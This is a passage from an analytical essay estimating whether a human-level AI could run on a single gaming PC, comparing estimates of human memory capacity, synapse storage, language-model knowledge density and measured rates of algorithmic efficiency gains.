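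Suppose a model has 1.6 trillion parameters of one byte each. An H100 GPU has 80 GB of memory, so the model needs 20 of them. One token requires 3.2 trillion operations, which 20 cards can do in about 0.05 milliseconds, but fetching the parameters from memory takes 27 milliseconds. The processors therefore spend about 0.2% of the time calculating and the rest waiting for data.

Companies with many customers can avoid most of this waste. They handle requests from, say, 100 users together and fetch each parameter once for all of them, which could raise the useful share of the time to 20%. A single user can't do this, because the model has to finish each token before it can start the next. Running a large model alone at a reasonable speed might cost a thousand times what a provider would charge.

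A human-level AI on a home PC would be in the same position as that lone user, running on a card with about the same imbalance as the H100. Whether one card is enough therefore depends on how much data the AI has to hold and how much of it the card has to read for each step of the AI's thinking. As with arithmetic, most estimates start from the brain.

### What a person learns in a lifetime

In 1986 Thomas Landauer, a researcher at Bell Communications Research (not the physicist behind Landauer's principle), estimated the contents of human memory from experiments. Merkle (1988) describes the method in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* People read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music or nonsense syllables. Minutes or days later they took tests, often with true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, so that even a vague memory would help. Landauer could often compare their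 scores with those of people who had never seen the material, which showed how much anyone could guess. He then divided the amount remembered by the time spent learning it.

Landauer's answer was about two bits per second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime, that comes to somewhat more than 10⁹ bits, or a few hundred megabytes. Merkle considers this accurate only to within a factor of about ten, and notes that Landauer did not measure skills such as riding a bicycle.

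Language takes up little of the total. In *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) added up what an adult has to know about the sounds, words, meanings and grammar of English and got 12.5 million bits. Yudkowsky has suggested that a superintelligence could probably fit human-level intelligence onto a 286, a processor from 1982 that can address 16 MB of memory. English alone would fill about a tenth of that. Byrnes suspects that 16 MB is too little for everything else a person needs to know.

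A more recent estimate starts from the speed of human behaviour. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, found that people act, perceive and memorise at around 10 bits per second. A very fast typist makes ten keystrokes a second, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives a rate of about 10 bits per second. A memory champion took 12.74 seconds to learn the order of a shuffled pack of cards, which contains 226 bits, a rate of 18 bits per second. The record for memorising binary digits works out at 5 bits per second.

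At 10 bits per second, a person who learned day and night for 100 years would take in just under 4 GB, or 7 GB at the card champion's speed. Zheng and Meister add 0.8 GB for the whole human genome, in case all of it helps to wire the brain, and conclude that a brain never needs to represent more than about 5 GB.

As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, the figure of 10 bits per second counts only the differences that change the outcome of a task, such as which key someone presses but not how hard. It measures what people can put to use, and their brains may take in more. Some activities are also faster than the average. Zheng and Meister's list gives up to 45 bits per second for reading, which would come to 18 GB over the same 100 sleepless years.

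The brain might also store things that people never consciously notice. Zheng and Meister doubt that this adds much, citing kittens raised among vertical stripes. The stripes changed the wiring of the kittens' visual cortex, but the kittens had learned only that lines in their world fell within a range of 40 degrees instead of 180, which is about two bits of information. The example works for simple statistics like this, but it is less convincing for skills such as recognising faces, where there is much more to learn.

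Byrnes reached 10 GB by comparing people with language models. He guesses that GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, could fit into 100 GB with little loss, and that it knows a hundred times as much as any person about the things language models know, from grammar to celebrity gossip. One person's knowledge of those things would then take about 1 GB. At least a tenth of the cortex seems to store this kind of information, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 GB. As a check, he calculates that a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate 10 GB, and that rate seems to him, if anything, too high.

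Both inputs are guesses. A reply published with the essay objects that the argument assumes its conclusion by taking for granted that a 2022 language model already had all the information needed for human-level language, when the hardest question is how much capacity that level requires. Byrnes responds by asking what the missing information would be. He argues that it can't be hearing, vision or movement control, because researchers have built models that do at least a decent job of each, and he believes all of those would compress to less than 1 GB.

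### What the synapses could hold

Much larger figures come from counting synapses. To turn a count into bytes, we need to know how many different strengths a synapse can have. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) worked this out from electron-microscope images of a tiny block of rat hippocampus, a region that helps form new memories.

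They looked for places where one axon had made two synapses on the same branch of the same neuron. Both synapses in a pair have had the same history of signals, so if experience sets a synapse's strength, the two should be equally strong. The size of a synapse is a good guide to its strength. Within pairs, size typically varied by only about 8%, even though the largest synapses in the sample were 60 times the size of the smallest. An ideal observer could tell apart about 26 sizes across that range, so a synapse's size can store about 4.7 bits.

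The result comes from only about 20 pairs in one part of the brain in a few rats, and "tell apart" means being right 69% of the time. Raising that threshold to 76% hardly changes the result, giving 23 sizes, or 4.5 bits.

At 4.7 bits each, 10¹⁴ synapses would hold 59 TB, which would take more than 1,800 RTX 5090s to store. A commonly repeated estimate for the brain is higher, at 2.5 petabytes, enough to save a one-megabyte photograph every second for almost 80 years. John von Neumann arrived at 10²⁰ bits by estimating all the nerve impulses in a lifetime, but that counts every signal sent, which is almost certainly far more than anyone remembers.

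A synapse can also carry information through its location. According to *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia*, if a new synapse could grow onto any of *N* neurons, its location can carry up to log₂ *N* bits, so 1,000 possible neurons would add about 10 bits. But this limit assumes that every synapse can be inspected directly. The brain has to recover memories through its neurons' spikes, and may recover much less.

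The figure of 4.7 bits may also be too high for a typical synapse. A commenter on the essay about memory bandwidth, apparently Jacob Cannell, believes that larger synapses store about 5 bits but a typical one stores less than 1, because many synapses barely work. The commenter had earlier estimated the brain's capacity at 10¹⁵ bits, or 125 TB, but now thinks that is probably too high.

Synapses may not be the brain's only store of memories. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (Cook, 2026) lists some of the evidence. Fruit-fly larvae that learn to avoid a smell still avoid it as adults, although the relevant synapses break down during metamorphosis. Most of the spines that carry synapses in the hippocampus are replaced every two weeks, yet memories can last much longer. Cook's own proposal, that the machinery for reading genes also stores memories, is speculative. If something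 like it is true, counting synapses would miss part of the brain's capacity, but estimates based on what people remember would be unaffected.

### Why the two counts differ so much

The 50 TB that Zheng and Meister get from synapses is 10,000 times their 5 GB figure. Byrnes's 10 GB works out at only about a thousandth of a bit per synapse. These figures can all be right, because the low ones are estimates of how much information a brain has stored and the high ones are estimates of how much it could store. Byrnes illustrates the difference with a language model that has an enormous capacity, at 100 billion parameters, but has learned almost nothing because it has trained on a single token.

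The brain also has to store many things more than once. The visual cortex consists of perhaps hundreds of thousands of small columns, each handling its own patch of the visual field. All of them need to detect edges, and each probably has to learn how separately. An image-recognition program can learn to detect an edge once and use the same parameters everywhere in the picture.

Vision takes up only 18% of the cortex, so this can't explain the whole gap. Byrnes suggests more broadly that a synapse calculates as well as stores information. A computer can fetch one fact from memory and use it in a thousand calculations, but the brain has no separate memory to fetch from, so it may need a thousand synapses for the same fact, one for each calculation.

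Spare capacity could also help with learning. In a June 2024 correction, Byrnes proposes that most of the cortex's capacity is used to track a huge number of hypotheses about the world. Nearly all of them are false, but the brain keeps a tiny degree of belief in each in case evidence for it builds up. That would explain why AI developers often get better results by training a large model and then shrinking it than by training a small one from the start. Once training has picked out the good hypotheses, the developers can discard the rest.

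If this is right, a finished AI could run with far less memory than the brain has. But this is a theory about why the gap exists, and nobody has shown that the brain's extra memory would be useless to a running AI.

### Byrnes's sum and its correction

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* originally argued that a person's knowledge takes up at most about 10 GB, which would fit in the RTX 4090's 24 GB of memory. The card can read 1,000 GB a second, so it could read all 10 GB 100 times a second. If a thought lasts 0.3 seconds, that allows 30 complete passes per thought, which Byrnes thinks is very likely enough.

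The AI probably wouldn't need to read its whole memory several times a second. People often fail to connect two things they know until they are reminded of one of them. Byrnes imagines showing a friend a painting that looks like a silly drawing from their schooldays. The friend sees the resemblance only after being reminded of the drawing. If the friend's mind searched all its memories several times a second, the reminder would be unnecessary, so most human memories must stay inactive until something prompts them.

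A running AI also needs memory for whatever it is currently thinking about. Byrnes expects this to be small, since the cortex has only about 20 billion neurons and a program could store a little information about the recent activity of each. But even one byte per neuron comes to 20 GB, which together with 10 GB of knowledge would exceed the memory of an RTX 4090. Byrnes could reply that an AI need not track individual neurons, but then the neuron count would no longer be evidence that working memory is small.

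The June 2024 correction also raised the 10 GB limit to 100 GB. A reader had reminded Byrnes of people with extraordinary memories, in particular Kim Peek, who supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes thinks the text of that many books might compress to about 3 GB, which would fit within his original limit, but Peek also memorised telephone books, which are harder to compress. Byrnes didn't know whether Peek could have learned 9,000 books of random letters, or whether he stored exact images of the pages, so he raised the limit to be safe.

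This was a precaution rather than a new measurement. Zheng and Meister consider the evidence for photographic memory weak, because anyone with one would win every memory contest, and the champions manage only about 10 bits per second. At that speed, absorbing 3 GB would take 76 years without sleep. Either Peek learned much faster than the champions, he remembered less than people said, or the books compress to less than Byrnes thought. The last is quite possible, since 9,000 books of 100,000 words each come to about 0.6 GB if English carries one bit per character.

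If each pass had to read 100 GB, the RTX 4090's bandwidth would allow 10 passes a second, or three per thought. That may still be enough, because if each pass produced one token, as in a language model, the AI would write more than seven words a second, much faster than people speak.

The bigger problem is that 100 GB doesn't fit on one graphics card. It would take five RTX 4090s or four RTX 5090s. A PC could keep the surplus in its ordinary memory, but the RTX 4090's connection to the rest of the computer carries only about 32 GB a second, so moving the other 76 GB to the card would take more than two seconds. Keeping the surplus there would work only if the AI rarely needed most of its knowledge and could predict which parts to fetch.

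Byrnes nevertheless kept his 75% estimate for the gaming PC. He says in a footnote that the change from 10 to 100 GB makes little difference because he had already allowed plenty of room for error. He thinks a human-level AI must keep learning while it works, so the brain's surplus capacity could matter even after the initial training. But he guesses that updating all those unlikely hypotheses accounts for less than 1% of the brain's activity. The rest of the time, the AI could use a much smaller, compressed store of its main beliefs. He also expects future researchers to find ways around any shortage of memory bandwidth.

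These answers address bandwidth better than capacity. An AI that updates its unlikely hypotheses only 1% of the time still has to store them. The 100 GB figure is an upper limit, so the home-PC claim depends on the AI actually needing less than about 25 GB, or on it keeping most of its knowledge off the graphics card.

### Does compact storage cost more computation?

Jacob Cannell read a draft of the essay and disagreed. His main criticism, as Byrnes understands it, is that Byrnes did not count the extra computation needed to save memory. If somebody squeezed the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses into 10 GB, the argument goes, running the result would take much more arithmetic.

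A reply published with the essay makes an argument close to Cannell's, using an example from computer graphics. A program can store a three-dimensional scene in a small neural network, but it then has to use every parameter to find the colour at any one point. It could instead store the scene in a large table and look up only the few entries it needs. The table needs far more memory but much less computation. According to the reply, the brain is like the table and a language model is like the small network.

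The same reply estimates the bandwidth needed to run a brain-like network. About 10¹⁴ spikes arrive at synapses every second, and the computer has to fetch about one byte for each. A company can spread each fetch across many users, but a computer running a single mind can't, so it needs the full 10¹⁴ bytes a second. An RTX 4090 supplies 10¹², so the job takes 100 cards.

A hundred RTX 4090s would have enough bandwidth but not enough storage. They have 2.4 TB of memory in total, and 10¹⁴ synapses at one byte each need 100 TB, or more than 4,000 cards. Cannell has separately argued that training a human-level AI would take about 1,000 GPUs, because of memory and not arithmetic. A thousand H100s hold 80 TB, which is close to the 100 TB estimated from the synapse count. But Cannell's estimate is for training, so it doesn't directly contradict the claim that a human-level AI could run on a home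 PC.

Byrnes replies that if the brain used all that memory to save computation, it should get more thinking out of each operation than GPT-3 does. But he had estimated that it gets about a tenth as much, and the critic had estimated that the two are about equal, so neither estimate shows the large saving the objection depends on. Byrnes adds that if the brain does save computation this way, it must be doing far less than 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which would make his conclusion about arithmetic safer.

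Cannell also objected that GPT-3 can't know a hundred times as much as a person, because people are more capable. Byrnes thinks people are ahead because they can work out how to do things they have never done before, which he attributes to differences in how brains learn rather than to knowing more. Cannell again replies that the brain needs its large network to learn from little data.

Byrnes has the stronger argument about knowledge, since language models show that a dense network can store a great deal of it in little space. The argument about learning is still open. Byrnes lowered his probabilities slightly after hearing from Cannell, and he says one of the most likely ways he could be badly wrong is if an AI needs 10–100 TB of memory.

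### How much a language model can store

Byrnes assumes that 10 GB of information takes up 10 GB of memory, but language models don't store information that densely. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented biographies and measured how many of the facts the models had learned. The models stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter, even when each parameter took up only 8 bits of memory. With 4 bits of memory per parameter, they stored about 0.7 bits of knowledge.

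John Morris and colleagues, in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), trained models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn and can only be memorised. They found that the models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. The models used at least 16 bits of memory per parameter, so the share of memory that held information was about the same, a little under a quarter.

An RTX 5090 has room for 32 billion 8-bit parameters, ignoring the space needed for context. At two bits of knowledge per parameter, they could store 8 GB of knowledge. The next table applies this ratio of four bytes of memory per byte of knowledge to the estimates of what a person stores.

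| Estimate of what a person stores | Information | Memory in a language model | RTX 5090s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer | a few hundred MB | 1–2 GB | 1 |
| Zheng and Meister, including the genome | 5 GB | 20 GB | 1 |
| Byrnes, original limit | 10 GB | 40 GB | 2 |
| Byrnes, corrected limit | 100 GB | 400 GB | 13 |

So if Landauer or Zheng and Meister are right, a model that stored knowledge as today's language models do could fit a lifetime's learning onto one gaming card. But the card could not hold a model with even Byrnes's original figure of 10 GB of knowledge. His claim then needs either a lower figure for human memory or a method that packs knowledge more tightly.

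An AI could also keep rarely used facts on the PC's disk and look them up when needed. Only the knowledge it needs in order to think, including knowing what to look up, would have to stay on the card. None of these estimates separates that knowledge from the rest.

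## How far can better algorithms cut the hardware needed?

In an exchange Byrnes quotes in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky how much people could gain on existing hardware by improving only the algorithms. Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence could probably run a human-equivalent mind at human speed on a 286, a processor from 1982, perhaps with worse fine motor control. He thought human programmers might only be able to reduce the hardware needed to a home computer from 1995.

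Byrnes knows of no written argument for either limit. One objection to the 286 is that it could not process live video, which takes at least a few operations per pixel per frame. At 640 × 480 pixels and 30 frames a second, three operations per pixel come to about 28 million operations a second, while Intel's fastest 286 ran at about 12.5 million clock cycles a second. This rules out human-level vision at ordinary resolution, but not human-level science, since blind people do science and an AI could work entirely with text.

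The 286's 16 MB of memory is harder to get around. Zheng and Meister estimate that a person needs to store 5 GB, about 300 times as much. A program can sometimes recompute a result instead of storing it, but Byrnes thinks the 286 is too slow for that. A typical home computer of 1995 had no more than 16 MB of memory either, though its hard disk could have held the few hundred megabytes that Landauer thought a person remembers. Its processor did roughly 10⁸ operations a second, a thousandth of even Byrnes's most heavily discounted estimate for the brain. For the 1995 claim to be true, the algorithm would have to be far more efficient than any estimate based on the brain suggests.

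One reason to take that possibility seriously is that, as Christiano points out, superhuman chess takes less computation than an insect's brain does, even though people used to think that chess drew on all of a strong player's intelligence. He suspects that AIs at about the level of a crow could do a significant part of people's intellectual work, but that another part needs much more. He thinks that science clearly makes better use of a human brain than chess does, but that nobody knows how much better.

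Chess programs are unusually easy to shrink. The rules fit on a page, so a program needs to know almost nothing about the world, and every game ends in a clear result, so it can learn from millions of games against itself. Some scientific work also gives clear results, because a computer can check a proof or run a piece of code, but very little of it requires so little knowledge. A chemist has to know many facts about particular substances, and a better algorithm can't supply a melting point that the program has neither been given nor been able to measure. Better algorithms may therefore cut the hardware needed for scientific reasoning, as they did for chess, but probably not the hardware needed to store scientific knowledge.

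### Computation needed for training

Claims about how much more efficient AI gets each year may refer to the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance, the cost of running a model at that level, or the number of parameters it needs. The number of parameters matters most for a home PC, because the PC only has to run a finished AI and memory is what it is most likely to run short of. Researchers have been measuring training efficiency the longest.

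Ngo cited a 44-fold improvement over seven years in his question to Yudkowsky. The figure comes from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They worked out how much computation later networks needed in training to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. They also noted that gains from algorithms and hardware multiply, so an algorithm that needs 44 times less computation, run on a chip ten times as fast, reaches the same accuracy 440 times as fast.

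Language models have improved faster. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, used hundreds of published models to estimate a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or 2.8-fold a year.

A later study, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), covers a broader range of abilities by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. No single benchmark can track progress for long, because AI soon gets nearly full marks on it. The study rated each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, choosing the ratings that best predicted the scores. A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's ability.

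They then separated the effect of better algorithms from the effect of more computation with a simple equation:

ability = *k* × ln(training FLOP) + *b*

Here *k* is how much ability a model gains from more computation, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of *k* comes from comparing large and small models from the same family, because the developer had trained these in the same way. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

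The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Only three model families had enough data, and all were generations of Meta's LLaMA. The second generation implies a fourfold improvement a year and the third implies twentyfold, a difference that Ho and colleagues could not explain. Their full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. They also left out distilled models, because the computation used to train a distilled model doesn't include what went into the larger model it learned from.

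Evidence from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, supports the same conclusion. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a curve showing that the company's models have kept getting better at predicting text. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that much of the recent gain in capabilities came from better algorithms and not only from more computation. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that because this describes only most of the models, the very largest could have taken more.

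Even that much computation would take an RTX 4090 about 3,000 years at 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. The amount of training computation also doesn't determine a model's size, because a developer can use the same amount to train a large model briefly or a small one for longer.

IT之家 also reports McCandlish's view that progress may speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. Byrnes assumed that AIs would do little of this work in the three years he allowed for refinement. If McCandlish is right, those three years would allow more refinement than Byrnes assumed.

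### The cost of running a model

Prices have fallen faster than training requirements. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

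The price of a new level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge extra while it is the only one selling that level of performance, until competition removes the premium. A reader of their article added that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so subsidies may explain part of the fall in price.

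In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate how much of the fall in AI prices comes from better algorithms, since price cuts due to competition or subsidy don't help anyone fit a model onto a graphics card. They collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and counted every token a model used on a benchmark, including reasoning tokens. The price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. They then looked only at open-weight models, which any company can offer, so nobody can charge much more than the hardware costs. After also dividing out the falling price of hardware, they estimated that better algorithms cut the price about threefold a year.

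But they found that the cost of running the best model available rose between threefold and 18-fold a year, because developers made their models larger and had them reason for longer. About half of the progress on the GPQA Diamond benchmark was associated with this extra spending. The hardware needed for an established ability can therefore be falling towards what a home PC has, while the newest abilities need more hardware than ever.

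### The number of parameters

*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to perform equally well. For example, a model with 2 billion parameters that performs as well as a reference model with 6 billion has a density of 3.

The reference curve came from training six small models of 5 million to 800 million parameters and measuring how their errors fell with size and amount of training. Larger published models were used to convert those errors into scores on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. Among 29 open-weight models released since 2023, the highest density doubled every 3.3 months, an increase of about 12-fold a year. MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released in February 2024, matched or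 beat Mistral-7B, which came out four months earlier and has nearly three times as many parameters.

The trend applies only to some kinds of ability, so it does not mean that every AI ability that needs a data centre today will soon fit on a gaming card. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, argues that reasoning and following instructions are procedures, which a better design can express in fewer parameters, but that isolated facts cannot be compressed this way. For example, if a model has stored only that a university was founded in the last 500 years or so, it needs about nine more bits to record the year, however good its design.

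Li tested this with 1,400 questions about increasingly obscure facts that a model could not deduce, such as when an institution opened or what a little-known computer scientist works on. If the densing law applied to facts, models of a given size should have improved by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 open-weight models of known date, the improvement was 0.13 points a month, too small to distinguish from zero.

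Obscure facts are an extreme case, and a scientist can look most of them up. Still, Li's result weakens any forecast that applies one rate of shrinkage to a whole model, because the procedural part may keep shrinking until facts make up most of the model.

The estimates differ widely even though all of them concern better AI from the same or less hardware:

| Quantity | Period | Improvement per year |
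|---|---|---|
| Training computation, image recognition | 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Training computation, language models | 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Training computation, many benchmarks | to 2025 | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) |
| Price of a given score | 2023–2026 | 13-fold |
| Price of a given score, algorithms only | 2024–2025 | 3-fold |
| Parameters for a given score | 2023–2024 | 12-fold |
| Parameters for obscure facts | to 2026 | none detected |

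The 12-fold and threefold figures are hard to reconcile. If models of equal ability had 12 times fewer parameters each year, they would need 12 times less arithmetic per token, and better algorithms alone should have cut running costs at least that fast. The two studies cover different years and benchmarks, which may explain some of the difference. Another likely reason is that recent small models write many more tokens to reach the same answer, which raises the cost but not the parameter count. The small reference models may also be a poor guide to large ones. Threefold is the safer figure for planning, although it measures cost, not memory.

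### How the savings arise

Distillation transfers ability from a large model to a small one. At each step in a text, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token. The small model learns to reproduce the large model's probabilities, or trains on text the large model wrote, and so gets more guidance than ordinary text would give. The method requires a large model that already has the ability, so the first human-level AI is unlikely to be a distilled one.

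Distillation also tends to lower a model's density, meaning its capability per parameter. Xiao and colleagues found this when they compared models with their compressed versions, and pruning (deleting the parameters that matter least) usually had the same effect. The compressed models still took less computing power to run.

Quantisation gives a large saving that developers can't repeat. Going from 16 bits per parameter to four shrinks a model to a quarter of its size, and going all the way to one bit would shrink it only another fourfold. Four bits may already be too few for storing facts. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, going from eight bits to four cut the knowledge stored in each parameter by about two-thirds. A four-bit model would therefore hold about 30% less knowledge than an eight-bit model that takes up the same memory, despite having twice as many parameters.

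A mixture of experts reduces the arithmetic and memory bandwidth a model needs, but not the memory capacity. Li found that the total number of parameters predicts how much knowledge such a model holds better than the number it uses per token. Gundlach and colleagues found that mixtures of experts were often the cheapest open-weight models at medium and high scores, while conventional models were cheaper at the lowest scores. They suspect that each expert has to reach a minimum size to be useful.

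Developers can also train a small model for much longer. The reference curve in *Densing Law of LLMs* has a standard form that shows what this can achieve:

error = *a* / *N*^α + *b* / *D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to their data. More training makes the second term smaller, so a small model can match a larger one that had less training. But the first term depends only on the model's size, so once the second term is close to zero, further training on the same kind of data barely helps. To improve the model further, the developer needs better data, a better design or more parameters.

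Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP. For 27 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, that is 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a sixtieth of the 10²⁶ that Anthropic mentioned. A large developer can easily afford to train a home-sized model for far longer than would be efficient if training were the only cost. It recovers the extra cost when many people run the model, because a smaller model makes each token cheaper.

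The remaining technique is to let the model reason for longer before it answers. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, tries alternatives and checks its work. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that moving from conventional to reasoning models helped as much as a tenfold increase in training computation.

By reasoning for longer, a model that fits on a home PC's graphics card can sometimes do the work of one that doesn't, but it takes more time. An RTX 5090 can write at most about 105 tokens a second with the four-bit Qwen 3.8 27B, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning take a minute and a half and a million take more than two and a half hours. A small model that reasons at length may therefore reach human-level quality but not the human speed that Byrnes's claim requires. Longer reasoning also uses more memory as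 the text grows, and it can't supply a fact that the model lacks and can't deduce.

### Do small machines gain less?

In the same paper, Gundlach and colleagues raise a serious doubt about the measured rates. To find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, they removed improvements one at a time from a small, modern language model. They measured how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements had reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but the improvements overlapped, so their combined gain was only a factor of 7.9.

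Some inventions were too hard to test in this way, so the researchers took estimates from other studies: about twofold for mixture of experts, threefold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of dividing text into tokens. That brought the total to 76-fold, leaving a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

They found much of the missing gain by comparing algorithms at different scales of training. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM after 2017. In small experiments, the LSTM needed about eight times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, but 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the trend to 2023 training runs of about 10²² FLOP gave the transformer a 352-fold advantage. The total gain was 3,360-fold, including a smaller gain from a better balance between model size and training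 data, and the rest of the improvements. Measured on a logarithmic scale, 88% of the total came from changes that help more as training gets bigger. For a run of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms might have improved 20-fold, less than hardware did over a similar period.

This is a long extrapolation. The experimental models had at most 29 million parameters, a thousandth of Qwen 3.8 27B's, and a small error in the trend's slope would become large at 10²² FLOP. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had also looked for gains that depend on scale and concluded that they were negligible. But that study relied on historical models, which used both newer algorithms and more computation over time, so the two effects are hard to separate. Experiments that change one thing at a time are better evidence, even small ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the dependence on scale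 as established. It considers an extreme case in which better algorithms don't help until developers have enough training computation to use them.

"Scale" here means the computation used in training, and the machine that later runs the model can be small. Training the 27-billion-parameter model in the earlier example takes more than 100 times the computation of the 2023 runs, so the model would benefit from inventions that work best at large scale, and so would anyone who downloaded it to a home PC. However, the finding does limit people who want to train an AI on a few machines of their own.

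It could still affect small models indirectly. Gundlach and colleagues assume that developers increase model size along with the amount of training. A developer who keeps the model small enough for a gaming card and only trains it for longer may not get the full advantage, because part of the error depends only on the model's size.

The finding also affects who is likely to discover the necessary algorithms. Byrnes thinks a start-up or a university group might do it. But if the best ideas show little advantage in small experiments, such a group could try one and abandon it. The transformer's history mildly supports Byrnes's view, since an eightfold advantage at small scale is hard to miss.

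### From 1 TB to one graphics card

Suppose the first human-level AI needs 1 TB of memory. To fit on an RTX 5090, which has 32 GB, it has to shrink by a factor of 31, or about five halvings. If its size halves every 3.3 months, as the densing law implies, shrinking that much would take 16 months. If it shrinks threefold a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to better algorithms, it would take a little over three years.

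Byrnes allows three years of refinement. At the faster rate, the AI would then need about half a gigabyte and would run on almost any computer. At the slower rate, it would need 37 GB, slightly too much for the card. Quantisation might shrink it enough to fit if the original used 16 bits per parameter, but not if its developers had already cut that to four.

Both calculations assume that everything in the model can shrink. Suppose the AI has to hold the 5 GB of knowledge that Zheng and Meister attribute to a person, and that this takes up 20 GB, as it would in today's language models. Shrinking the other 980 GB to fit the remaining 12 GB would then take 21 months at the faster rate and four years at the slower one. With Byrnes's original figure of 10 GB, the knowledge alone would take up 40 GB, and the AI would never fit unless it kept some of that knowledge on disk or somebody found a denser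 way to store it.

These rates may not last. At the densing law's pace, a model as capable as the four-bit Qwen 3.8 27B would shrink from 17 GB to the 286's 16 MB in less than three years, which is hard to believe if the model has to know anything about the world. The trend must slow down somewhere, but the data don't show where. Prices already fall much more slowly two years after an ability first appears, and the last few halvings of a model's size may take longer for similar reasons.

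The measured rate of past progress also depends on which method is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. Someone who made only the first comparison could report rapid progress every year even though nobody had improved on the current method.

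Some recent evidence supports the faster rate. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the best models that run on a consumer graphics card a year or less behind the frontier. But that comparison, like most of the others, uses test scores, and none of the comparisons measures how quickly the hardware needed to do original science is shrinking.

If Byrnes is right that AI needs new ideas to do science at von Neumann's level, the AI that does it may not be a language model of the present kind, and rates of algorithmic progress measured on language models may not apply to it. Its first version could use far more hardware than it needs and improve quickly. The first version could also be close to the smallest possible size, in which case that size would determine whether it could run on a home PC.

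## What can AI on a home PC do today?

On 3 December 2026 Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that runs on one gaming graphics card. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for any one token. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes it as a model for local use and coding.

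The testing company Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into one score, its Intelligence Index. The new model scores 25 at its highest reasoning setting, according to the Chinese technology news report *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (智东西, 2026). That is five points above Qwen 3.8 27B and higher than any other model with fewer than 150 billion parameters. The best home model is now close to a cheap commercial one, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which scores 28. GPT-6 Luna is the successor to GPT-5.6 Luna, the model that answered PhD-level science questions for 0.04 cents each.

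Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, lists 57 billion parameters on the model's download page, more than the 35 billion in its name. Most of the difference is a lookup table indexed by short sequences of tokens. For each new token, the PC fetches only the few entries that match the latest text. In InsiderLLM's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here*, Mark Bartlett reports that the table takes up 11.5 GB and works well from the PC's ordinary memory or its solid-state drive. The rest of the model fitted into 22.3 GiB on an RTX 3090, a 24 GB gaming card from 2020, and the model wrote about 127 tokens a second. Forcing the table onto the card made the model 60 times slower. On a 12 GB RTX 3060, the model wrote 34 tokens a second.

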